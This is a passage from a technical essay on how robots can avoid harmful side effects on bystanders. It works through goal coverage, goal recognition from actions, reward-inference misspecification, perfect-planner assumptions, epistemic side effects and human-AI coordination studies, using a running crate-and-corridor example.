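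For this reason, the researchers suggest giving the robot a large set of alternatives, which reduces the risk of the worst mistake but doesn't eliminate harm. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal square, while the robot's set also included one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. Adding that path led to a regret of 0.67. Most of the other sets were random, so the averages show how harmful each kind of mistake can be, but not how often designers would make it. The advice applies only to alternatives, because a longer list of goals can crowd out the real ones.

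### Requiring every state to belong to some goal

Designers can also try to rule out missing goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a goal as the set of states in which it counts as attained. They require the list of goals to cover every state in the model, so that each state belongs to at least one goal. This also keeps their measure of a person's power from being negative. The measure is the logarithm of a sum over goals, and whatever state the person is in, at least one goal is already attained and contributes 1 to the sum.

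Requiring only that the goals cover every state is a weak requirement. A single goal containing every state satisfies it, but that goal is always attained, so no action ever makes it less attainable. Coverage also allows the coarse goal "Ana is in the tool store", which counts as attained with or without tools.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider treating each state as a separate goal, as Krakovna and colleagues did when they defined future tasks in 2020. Ana in a store with tools and Ana in a store without them are then different goals, and throwing out the tools makes the first unattainable. If any state in the model becomes unreachable, the value of some goal falls.

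A list of every state soon becomes too long to handle. In Sokoban with three boxes, Krakovna and colleagues' exact method ran out of memory. They replaced it with a neural network that estimated values for goals sampled from states the agent had visited. The agent using this network caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

The every-state list also depends on how finely the model describes the world. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, every goal counts equally, and being able to choose with certainty between *k* goals is worth log₂ k bits. Suppose the paint cupboard contains ten light switches and the model records the position of each. Ignoring delays, access to the cupboard gives Ana 1,024 combinations to choose from, which adds 10 bits. Access to the tool store, where she can take or leave a drill, adds only 1 bit. A robot that had to block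 either the cupboard or the tool store would therefore block the tool store.

Heitzig and Potham propose the every-state list because hand-drawn goals can be too broad or come in too many variations, and both distort the measure. But a detailed state description can cause the same distortion, as it does with the light switches. Heitzig and Potham warn that poor choices of detail and of goals could lead to "wishful thinking", with models that are convenient but inaccurate. They also suggest weighting the goals by probabilities that the agent updates as it learns about people, which could shift weight from the switches to the drill.

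Neither coverage nor the every-state list can protect things that the model doesn't describe. If the robot's model records the positions of people, crates and doors but not what the rooms contain, a full tool store and an empty one are the same state in the model. The robot can then make every state a goal and still throw out the tools without a penalty.

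## Reading people's goals from their actions, and getting them wrong

The robot can watch what people do and give more weight to the goals their actions suggest, instead of weighting every goal on a list equally. Inferring what someone is trying to do from their actions so far is called goal recognition. It could remove the light switches and the imaginary painter from the robot's calculation, since nobody ever heads for the paint cupboard. It could also remove the tool store if Ana appears to be heading elsewhere.

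### From one step to a penalty

The robot starts with a list of candidate goals and gives each a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before anyone has moved. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that someone with goal *g* would take action *a*. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational rule:

P(a | g) ∝ exp(β · Q_g(a))

Here Q_g(a) is minus the cost of reaching *g* if the person takes action *a* first, so actions that lengthen the journey are less likely. If β is 0, the person picks actions at random, and if β is very large, she almost always takes the shortest way. After each action the robot applies Bayes' rule,

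P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) · P(g)

and uses the result as the prior for the next action. The last step is to decide how far to protect each goal, for instance by multiplying the loss for each goal by its probability.

Suppose Ana is standing between the tool store and the kitchen, and each step reduces her reward by 1. She wants to reach the store, but the floor on that side is wet, so she first steps towards the kitchen to get round it. The robot doesn't know about the wet floor. According to its model, someone who wants the store loses 2 by stepping towards the kitchen, because she has to take the step and then undo it. If the robot considers only these two goals and these two steps, and starts out thinking the goals equally likely, it now assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2β)) to her wanting the kitchen. That is 98% if β is 2 and 73% if β is 0.5.

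If the crate blocked the corridor, Ana would lose 8 if she wanted the store and, we assume, nothing if she wanted the kitchen. With β = 2, the probability that she wants the store is 0.018 after a single step, so the corridor's total is 0.018 × 8, or 0.14. The cupboard spot's total is 1, so the robot puts the crate in the corridor and blocks her way. With β = 0.5, the corridor's total is 2.2 and the robot leaves it clear. The robot's choice switches at a β of about 0.97. But a low β only delays the mistake. If the wet patch is large and Ana takes a second step towards the kitchen, the probability of the kitchen rises to 88% even with β = 0.5. The corridor's total then falls to 0.95, which is below 1, so the robot blocks it.

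A robot that knew about the wet floor would expect this first step whatever the person's goal, so the probabilities would stay at 50% and the corridor's total would be 4. Lowering β can't replace this knowledge, because β describes random mistakes, and a wet floor changes everyone's steps in the same way. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from descriptions in words, uses the same rule and notes that the rule accounts for deviations from the best action only if they aren't systematic.

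The way the robot turns probabilities into protection matters as well. The table shows the corridor's total after Ana's first step under three rules.

| Which goals the robot protects | Corridor's total, β = 2 | Corridor's total, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely goal | 0 | 0 |
| Every goal, in proportion to its probability | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| Every goal with a probability above 1%, in full | 8 | 8 |

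Protecting only the most likely goal fails at both values of β. The 1% rule keeps the corridor clear, but it would also send the crate to the yard whenever the painter's goal had a probability of 2%. With β = 2, the rule also stops protecting the store if Ana takes a second step towards the kitchen.

### Goal recognition as planning in reverse

Psychologists use this calculation to model how people judge one another. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. They told the participants that the dot was an intelligent alien, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. They modeled these judgments in several ways, all using the Boltzmann-rational rule but with different assumptions about goals.

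| What the model assumes | Correlation with people's judgments during the movement | Correlation with judgments about an earlier moment |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A final goal, possibly with a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| The goal is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged what the dot had been heading for earlier. Both experiments measured agreement with people's guesses. They can't show how often such guesses are right, because the researchers drew the dots' paths.

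The experiments show why it is hard to choose β. In the first one, the fixed-goal model fitted best with β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model with β = 2, the two values in the example with Ana. Baker and colleagues say that the fixed-goal model could explain detours only as noise, so it fitted best when it assumed people act more noisily. The best β therefore depends on what else the model leaves out, and a value that works for one model of Ana may be far too high for another.

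In some of the mazes, a wall stood between the dot and its goals. If the wall had a gap and the dot went round the wall anyway, people thought the goal just beyond the gap was less likely, but they didn't count the same movement against that goal when the wall was solid. The inference depends on which routes the observer believes were open, as it did for the shopper who hadn't noticed the cheaper peanuts. The robot in the wet-floor example misjudges the person's goal because it believes the direct way to the store was as good as any other.

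Computer scientists arrived at a similar method from automated planning, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) kept a candidate goal only if at least one of the optimal plans for it included all the observed actions. This rule works without β or priors, but it makes no allowance for mistakes, so Ana's step towards the kitchen would permanently rule out the tool store.

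A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the rule with a probability. For each goal, a planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood of the observations is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

In their example, an agent on an 11×11 grid takes a roundabout route to one of six goals. The 2009 rule would eliminate all six. With the new formula, goals A, B and C are the most likely until step 3, and C and D are the most likely after step 7. The true goal, E, stands out only after step 11. A robot that had to put down its crate at step 7 would have protected the wrong places.

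They also tested the method on six sets of planning problems. With an exact planner and only 10% of the actions visible, the method included the true goal among the most likely ones in 75% to 100% of problems, depending on the set. Once half the actions were visible, it did so in every problem. The conditions were favourable, though, because the true goal was always on the list of candidates, and in four of the six sets the actions came from an optimal plan.

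### A goal for now and a crate that stays

Goal recognition estimates what someone wants at the moment, but a crate may block a corridor for a week. Suppose Ana is going to the kitchen to drop off a letter and will want a tool afterwards. A robot that correctly infers her current goal gives the tool store a probability of 0 and blocks the corridor with the crate.

A changing-goal model can deal with this if the robot also uses it to look ahead. Suppose the model gives Ana a 5% chance of switching from one goal to the other after each step. Even if the robot is certain that she wants the kitchen now, the probability that she will want the store at some point within the next 20 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Ignoring discounting, the corridor's total is about 5.1, so the robot leaves it clear.

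A fixed-goal model also adjusts slowly when someone changes goals, because the earlier evidence still counts against the new one. If β is 0.5 and Ana walks ten steps towards the kitchen before turning round, the odds against the store being her goal are about 22,000 to 1. She has to walk nine steps back before its probability passes 12.5%, the level at which the robot starts keeping the corridor clear. If the model allows a 5% chance that she switches goals after each step, one step back raises the store's probability to about 18%.

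### The block on the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, measured what happens when an assistant acts on a mistaken guess. In their gridworld, a simulated person surrounded by heavy blocks was trying to reach a goal square. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. One version kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after each of the person's moves. Another ignored goals and increased the person's empowerment, which it estimated by simulating many possible futures and counting the distinct outcomes.

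Each figure below covers 100 trials with random goals. A trial failed if the person did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps, and the mean number of steps covers only successful trials. The person started either in the centre of the grid with a block on each side, or in a corner behind two blocks.

| Assistant | Person in the centre: success (mean steps) | Person in a corner: success (mean steps) |
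|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.51) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.24) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.1) |

The failures happened because the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and moved a block on top of it. The simulated person then walked up to the block and waited. This gave the assistant no new information, so it had no reason to move the block, and both stayed where they were until time ran out.

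This deadlock is worse than an ordinary wrong guess. If the robot wrongly thinks that Ana wants the kitchen but leaves the corridor clear, her next steps towards the store will correct the guess, whereas blocking the corridor prevents her from taking those steps.

Adding more candidates didn't prevent the deadlock. When every square was a candidate, the true goal was always on the list, yet the person in the centre reached it no more often than when it was missing from the list. With so many possible goals, the assistant was still too uncertain after a few moves to know which squares to keep free.

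The empowerment assistant succeeded every time but was slower than the goal-inferring assistant with a correct short list. It took nearly twice as many steps when the person started in the centre and about 20% more when the person started in a corner. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment would also have ended the deadlocks, because moving the block away from the waiting person would have let the person do more. They suggest combining the methods.

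The simulated person always moved straight towards the goal, which made the goal easy to infer, but couldn't complain or point, which made a wrong guess hard to correct. Real people differ in both respects. Du and colleagues ran a study in which 20 people played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, with an AI copilot sharing the controls. Players landed successfully in 33% of attempts when the copilot's training included a bonus based on a rough stand-in for empowerment, and in 17% without the bonus. Neither copilot kept an explicit list of goals, so the study doesn't repeat the gridworld comparison with real people. In both experiments, the assistant was meant to serve the person it affected. An assistant that only has to avoid harming bystanders would have less reason to move blocks, so it would have fewer chances to put one on somebody's goal, but it would also have less reason to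 remove one.

### Behaviour that fits none of the goals

In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) illustrate behaviour that is irrational whatever the goal with a cook who heats the oven when the possible goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, none of which needs an oven. A sensible method would respond to such behaviour by treating the goals as closer to equally likely. Masters and Sardina proved that the 2010 formula moves their probabilities further apart when the behaviour becomes less efficient by the same amount for every goal.

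Suppose two goals have Δ = 0 and Δ = 2, and β is 1. The leading goal then has a probability of 81%. If the person walks in a pointless four-step circle, both values of Δ rise by 4 and that probability rises to 88%. This happens because the likelihood 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)) can't exceed 1, which limits the leading goal's advantage while Δ is small. As Δ grows, the 1 in the denominator matters less and the advantage increases.

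In one of Masters and Sardina's gridworlds with three goals, an agent followed a zigzag path, and the formula gave 98% probability to one goal and then, about six steps later, 99% to another. The true goal could have been either or neither. A robot that put down its crate at the first of these moments would have been confident in its choice, and soon afterwards it would have been equally confident in a different one. They recommend removing the 1 from the denominator and lowering β when the observed path is inefficient for every candidate goal.

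This correction doesn't help with the wet floor. Ana's first step is inefficient only if she is going to the store. It is exactly what the robot expects of someone going to the kitchen, so β stays at its maximum of 1. The kitchen's probability is then 88%, the corridor's total is 0.95, and the robot blocks the corridor. This kind of check can detect when someone's behaviour fits none of the goals, but not when it fits the wrong one.

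Another approach is to model how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that people make partial plans and revise them as they go. Their method infers the goal and the plan together and extends its guesses about the plan with each new action. It recognised goals accurately even when the person failed or had to turn back, and did better than methods based on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

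### How much a slightly wrong model of a person matters

Goal recognition picks a person's goal from a list, while inverse reinforcement learning, or reward inference, estimates from behaviour how much the person values each outcome. A penalty that must compare Ana's loss with the robot's costs needs this kind of estimate, and researchers disagree about how badly a small error in the model of her behaviour can distort the result.

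Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one worrying and one reassuring result about how errors in a model of a person affect the reward inferred from their actions. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, a measure of how much its probabilities for the available actions differ from the person's. The worrying result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as you like in every situation, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half of the largest possible. The researchers constructed this person by changing the model only at the exact actions in the data, and they consider such an error unlikely in practice.

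The encouraging result depends on an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of an outcome makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/*c* times the average KL divergence, where *c* measures how strongly the assumption holds. A more accurate model of people therefore lowers the maximum expected error. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the assumption, but in their experiments with gridworlds and Lunar Lander, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward. This was true both for simulated biases and for a bias they derived from real people's play.

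Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to this way of measuring the error. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for reaching the tool store are numerically close, yet they make opposite behaviour optimal. They also object that log-concavity is mostly unexamined, and that the proofs assume only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. Their own measure is zero only when the two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order. Using it, they conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function."

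The two conclusions are more compatible than they sound, because Skalse and Abate ask when a model guarantees a small error for every reward a person might have, while Hong and colleagues ask what error to expect on average for one person under a favourable assumption. A guarantee would be more useful to the crate robot than an average, but the robot doesn't need the whole reward function, only an estimate of Ana's loss that falls on the correct side of the cupboard spot's total.

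Some errors are also much more serious than others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares how much misspecification the standard models of behaviour tolerate. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates none. This fits the 2009 recognition rule, which discards a goal after one odd step. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many kinds. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), these include a wrong β, which does not change how policies are ranked.

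In the example with Ana, everything depended on β because the robot had seen only one step. The theorem assumes that it has seen her complete pattern of behaviour, in which case a wrong β only rescales the reward. If Ana's β is 0.5 and the robot assumes 2, it infers a loss of 2 instead of 8 and still leaves the corridor clear. If its β were more than eight times too high, the inferred loss would fall below 1 and the robot would block the corridor, even with unlimited data.

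None of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about where actions lead or how much a person discounts the future. An AI that wrongly assumes Ana knows the detour is mistaken about where she thinks her actions lead. In a gridworld example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted simulated person goes to the bottom reward because the top one is too far away to figure in the plan. A robot that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In the paper's simulations, when the robot knew the type of irrationality, irrational behaviour sometimes made inference harder and sometimes easier. Using the wrong model impaired inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

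### Separating what people want from how they choose

A robot could try to learn both Ana's goals and her way of choosing from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue against this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, it is impossible to learn both a reward function and a model of behaviour from a single data set using only a preference for explanations that are simple overall.

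Suppose Ana keeps going to the kitchen. She may want to be there and plan well. She may want to reach the tool store but keep taking the same wrong turning. In principle, she may even want to avoid the kitchen but always do the opposite of what would serve her. Each explanation pairs a goal with a way of choosing, and all three predict the same trips, so an observer can't tell which is right by watching more of them.

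One response is to use data from other tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from their behaviour across several similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. That supports the impossibility result more than it answers it. Another response is to accept that assumptions are necessary and ask which ones are good. Baker and colleagues compare reading goals to vision, where the brain also works backwards from too little information and relies on strong prior knowledge. Their participants' judgments closely matched a model in which people act roughly rationally and sometimes change their goals. This suggests that people don't need to learn from scratch how others choose, though it doesn't show that their assumptions are correct.

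The third response is specific to option preservation. The robot doesn't have to decide between the explanations if the penalty for protecting the goals in all of them is small enough. Keeping the corridor clear carries a penalty of only 1, so the robot can leave open whether Ana's trips to the kitchen are mistakes. The difficulty returns when the penalty is large, or when so many explanations remain that every place for the crate is in somebody's way.

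### People who know the robot is watching

All the calculations so far assume that Ana would do the same if the robot weren't there. Masters and Sardina call this keyhole recognition, and note that many current methods assume it without saying so. But Ana may have stepped towards the kitchen to let the robot past with its crate. If so, the step is equally likely whatever she wants, but with β = 2 the robot still concludes with 98% confidence that she is going to the kitchen. More observation would make this worse, since she steps aside every time the robot approaches. The robot could end up concluding that nobody wants to go to the places where it causes the most inconvenience.

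People may also act so that the robot can recognise their goals, which is called intended recognition. Someone walking towards two doors that stand side by side can show early on which one she wants by veering towards it, though this makes her walk slightly longer. The 2009 rule would discard both doors because her path is no longer optimal for either. People seem to interpret such movements better than the rule does. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* discusses experiments in which people often recognised goals quickly and correctly from motion that was far from optimal, and took longer when the motion was optimal.

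*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) turns this into a method for animators. The method computes what a viewer applying Bayes' rule would infer from each of a character's actions, then picks actions that lead to the intended conclusion. A bystander could use the same method to mislead the robot. If Ana learned that it never puts a crate in front of someone who seems to be heading down a corridor, she could walk a few steps towards any space she wanted kept empty. The robot would then carry its crates to the yard to protect goals that nobody has.

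## Assuming that bystanders plan perfectly

Even if the robot knows that Ana wants the tool store, it still has to estimate how well she would get there with the crate in place. The easiest assumption is that she would take the best route. Standard planning algorithms calculate the best possible value, so a designer who uses them doesn't have to learn how Ana plans. In the crate example, this assumption gives an estimated loss of 0.5, when her actual loss is 8.

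### Optimal value and actual value

Let V* be the value that a perfect planner could attain at a goal, and V the value that a particular person will attain. V can't be higher than V*, and the planning gap, V* − V, measures how far the person falls short. If an action takes the world from the baseline *b* to the state sₐ, then

true loss − loss for a perfect planner = gap(sₐ) − gap(b)

A robot that assumes perfect planning therefore underestimates the harm whenever its action widens the gap. Ana's gap is 0 while the corridor is clear, because her usual route is also the best one. Blocking the corridor widens it to 7.5, which is the part of her loss that the robot misses.

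Any detour that Ana won't take has this effect, whatever her reason. She may not know about it. She may know that several doors connect the two halves of the building but not which ones lead to the store. Or she may see the right door and assume, without trying it, that it is locked. If she finds the detour with probability *q*, her expected loss is 8 − 7.5*q*. Blocking the corridor is the right choice only when *q* is above 0.93, because only then is her expected loss below 1, the loss from using the cupboard spot.

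A penalty based on V* also gives the robot no reason to keep routes simple. If the robot filled a hall with crates and left one winding path between them, the estimated loss would be 0 as long as that path was no longer than the old one.

The assumption can also overstate a loss. Suppose the building has a shortcut that Ana has never noticed, which would be worth 2 to her if she used it. Blocking it lowers V* by 2 and leaves V unchanged, so the robot would give up as much as 2 to keep clear a shortcut that nobody takes.

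### Keeping goals possible or keeping plans working

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, drew a similar distinction in symbolic planning, where a state is a list of true facts and each action adds or deletes facts. One agent carries out its plan, and then the others act. The plan has a goal side effect on somebody if she could have reached a goal before it but can't reach that goal afterwards by any sequence of her own actions. It has a policy side effect if the policy she was going to follow would have reached the goal before the plan but no longer does. A goal-preserving plan minimises goal side effects and a policy-preserving plan minimises policy side effects, with a weight for each goal or policy on a given list.

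If no sequence of actions reaches a goal, no policy does either, so every goal side effect also breaks any policy that used to work. But a policy can break while its goal stays reachable. In the researchers' example gridworld, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, which animals then can't enter. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck's direct route cuts the animals off from all three. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that includes cleaning cuts off only the wood. That plan still breaks two of the animals' three policies, because the raccoon also needs a new route to the fountain.

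To compute such plans, Klassen and colleagues translate the problem into an ordinary planning problem with costs, which existing software can solve. For policy preservation, the software must tick off each policy on the list after the truck reaches its goal. If a policy no longer works, ticking it off adds that policy's weight to the plan's cost. To check whether a policy still works, the software goes backwards from the animal's goal through the steps of the animal's plan, finding which facts must hold for the remaining steps to succeed.

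Goal preservation needs a longer search. The software saves a copy of the world as the truck leaves it, then looks for any sequence of actions that would let an animal reach its goal. If it finds one, it marks the goal as preserved, with no penalty. It then restores the copy and moves on to the next goal. Because the method counts any route the planning software can find, it assumes that the animals plan perfectly.

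Klassen and colleagues tested the translations on their truck world and on adaptations of three standard planning benchmarks. The table totals the results for ten of their twelve simulated problems, because the other two repeat one of the ten with irrelevant objects added.

| How the acting agent planned | Policies broken, out of 52 | Goals put out of reach, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| For its own goal only | 40 | 6 |
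| Changing as few facts as possible | 33 | 4 |
| Policy-preserving | 11 | Not reported |
| Goal-preserving | Not reported | 1 |

In seven of the ten problems, an agent that planned only for its own goal left every listed goal within reach, so a penalty for lost goals would have been 0. In those seven problems it still broke 26 of the 34 policies. How much harm this did depends on how easily the other agents could have found new plans, which the experiment doesn't measure. The researchers chose problems in which agents get in one another's way and present the results as a proof of concept, so the proportions may not carry over to real buildings. Planning took at most half a second without protection, but 5 to 10 seconds with policy preservation and 14 to 97 seconds with goal preservation, excluding translation time.

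In the crate example, the robot blocks the corridor under goal preservation because a route to the store still exists, so this approach can miss harm. Policy preservation keeps the corridor clear for Ana, but it can over-protect. Suppose the only person who uses the corridor is a caretaker who knows the detour well and would lose 0.5 by taking it. Blocking the corridor would break his usual plan, and policy preservation applies the full penalty for that. If the penalty is 10, the robot would carry the crate all the way to the yard, at a loss of 4, to save him 0.5.

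Klassen and colleagues mention a variant that would measure how much worse another agent does at its goal, instead of whether it can still succeed. This is close to a penalty on attainable value, and it again requires deciding whose planning to use in the calculation.

### What people know about their options

A robot can also take away knowledge. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) define epistemic side effects as changes to people's knowledge or beliefs that the AI's objective didn't specify. If someone changes your password, the account still exists but you no longer know how to get in. A robot can make a true belief false by moving something while nobody is looking. A true belief can also do harm. In one of their examples, there is a pandemic, and Bob stays away from a mall only because he thinks it is closed. His virtual assistant tells him it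 is open, so he goes and gets infected.

An ordinary value function can't represent these harms, because it assigns one number to each state even though two people in the same state may know different things. Klassen and colleagues therefore use a function V(*h*, *s*), where *h* is the history of what the person has observed and *s* is the actual state. She chooses her next action based on *h*, but its result depends on *s*. The robot's final reward includes the average of V(*h*, *s*) over the value functions she might have, as in the earlier method of Alamdari and colleagues.

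They tested this in a simulated kitchen. The robot could see everything, but the simulated person couldn't see into closed cupboards or watch the robot at work. Each action cost 1. The table shows the extra cost to the person after sharing the kitchen with each of three robots.

| Situation | Robot that ignores her | Robot that assumes she sees everything | Robot that models what she has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
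| She wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| She wants the cooking utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | She never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| The floor is wet, and the robot can knock over the warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The robot can leave a cupboard of expired food open | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The robot that assumed the bystander saw everything put the dishes and utensils in the right-hand cupboard, which would have been convenient for someone who knew they were there. It also knocked over the wet-floor sign, because it assumed she could already see that the floor was wet. The robot that modelled her observations put everything back in its original place, taking a penalty of 4, and walked round the sign, taking a penalty of 2.

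In the third situation, this robot's model wrongly predicted that she would look in the other cupboard if the first was empty. The mistake did no harm, because the robot already had enough reason to put the dishes back. But the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, and getting an accurate set is a large part of the problem.

Their reward accounts for false beliefs only if those beliefs lead the person to do worse. They suggest modelling beliefs explicitly, but point out that in classical logics of belief, people believe everything that follows from what they already believe. Such logics assume that people reason perfectly, which is similar to assuming that they plan their routes perfectly.

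A robot that models what people know can also find better ways to protect them. Suppose the robot can put up a sign pointing to the detour, for a penalty of 0.3, and Ana would follow it. Blocking the corridor and adding the sign then gives a total penalty of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which is better than the cupboard spot. A robot that assumes Ana already knows the detour would never put up the sign, because it would expect no benefit.

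Even a perfectly rational person may not know what a power-increasing robot will do next. For this case, Heitzig and Potham prove that the robot can do no better than commit in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway. They also prove that, in general, this commitment strictly increases the person's power, because she can take the policy into account when she plans.

### A measure of what people will attain

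Heitzig and Potham's own measure of power counts what a person will attain, given a model of how she behaves. It starts from her capability C at each goal *g*. If the goal is attained in state *s*, C is 1. If the world has come to an end without it, C is 0. Otherwise,

C_g(s) = γ · E[C_g(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and the average E uses the model's prediction of what she does when she pursues *g*, along with the behaviour of the robot and everyone else. C is therefore the probability that she attains the goal, discounted for delay. Her individual power, in bits, is

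I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

The parameter ζ is greater than 1, so reliable success at a few goals counts for more than unreliable success at many. With ζ = 2, the value they favour, someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has 1 bit of power. If each outcome instead happens with probability ½ whatever she does, her power is −1 bit.

Now suppose the robot can decide how many choices, *k*, to offer someone, where each choice leads to a different outcome and she wants one of them. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). Leaving out the discount, which lowers every figure by the same amount, her power is

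I = log₂ k − ζ · log₂((e^β + k − 1)/e^β)

Both terms grow with *k*, the first because she has more outcomes to choose from and the second because she makes more mistakes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of choices, k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about 6.4.

| Choices offered | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Her power, β = 2 | Power of a perfect chooser |
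|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 41 | 16% | 0 bits | 5.36 bits |

Expanding this person's choices from 6 to 20 reduces her power by 0.44 bits. A robot that assumed she chose perfectly would count the change as a gain of 1.74 bits. With 41 choices, she has no more power than with one.

The result is purely theoretical. It assumes that ζ is not 1; if it were, extra choices would always increase her power, even though she made mistakes. It also assumes the Boltzmann rule, under which she is equally likely to pick any of the wrong choices, so the twentieth adds as much risk of error as the second. If someone had sorted the choices sensibly, she could ignore most of them, and a long list would harm her less.

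Empowerment, the measure that Yang and colleagues used for bystanders, doesn't allow for their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham point out that it treats a person as fully rational. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer people as many choices as possible.

### Cooks who expected perfect partners

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports an early series of experiments on what happens when agents trained with near-optimal partners meet real people. The experiments used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared reward of 20. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves (self-play), and others by playing with a population of similar agents. A third kind calculated a near-optimal plan for both cooks and recalculated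 it after every move. A fourth learned to cook with a model trained on recordings of people to imitate how they played.

A mistake by the other player helps you in a competitive game but hurts you both in a cooperative one. In Carroll and colleagues' example, an agent chooses a branch of a game where it and its partner will score 8 if the partner then plays perfectly. The partner makes a mistake, and they score 1, the worst possible result. Similarly, if the crate robot blocks the corridor, its estimate of the harm is right only if Ana finds the detour.

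The self-play agents did far worse with a simulated person than with copies of themselves. Some would only move round the kitchen in one direction and kept colliding with anyone who went the other way. The planning agent did badly partly because it planned for a partner who moved as efficiently as possible. Giving it the simulated person's exact policy solved the problem, but the pair got stuck in loops when the agent used a model built from different recordings.

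Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation model scored significantly better overall than the self-play and population-trained agents. It beat them in three of the five kitchens and did about as well as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and the researchers suspected that this was because people adapted to the agents. In a cramped kitchen, for example, people learned to keep out of the way.

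Ana may also learn. Suppose she makes ten trips to the store, the figures in the crate example apply to each trip, and she discovers the detour after the second trip. Her total loss is 2 × 8 + 8 × 0.5 = 20. A model in which she plans perfectly from the start gives 5, and one in which she never learns gives 80.

Later researchers showed that agents don't necessarily need recordings of people, as long as they train with enough variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a test of four agents with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen. Only the agent trained on a diverse set of conventions did better than an expert human partner, with whom people averaged 3.25 points.

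Training an agent with partners of varying skill isn't enough if they all have the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and so cooks tomato soup, even though it takes more moves. An agent trained only with partners that maximise the game's reward has never encountered this behaviour, and it spoils the soup. A model that assumes people pursue the official goal well can't accommodate someone with a different goal.

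Carroll and colleagues had also suggested that self-play might work if one agent had to learn many different kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents trained this way cooperated successfully with people in kitchens new to the agents. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in many kitchens with partners saved at early, middle and late stages of learning, so it met both beginners and experts. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, it scored higher than all five other methods, including self-play across kitchens. The players also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

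All these agents were teammates who shared a reward with the person, but bystanders may have other goals and pay no attention to the robot. Still, the results suggest that a robot could assume a range of planners instead of one perfect planner. If only half the people who use the corridor would find the detour, the average loss from blocking the corridor is 4.25, so the robot leaves it clear.

### Assuming too little competence

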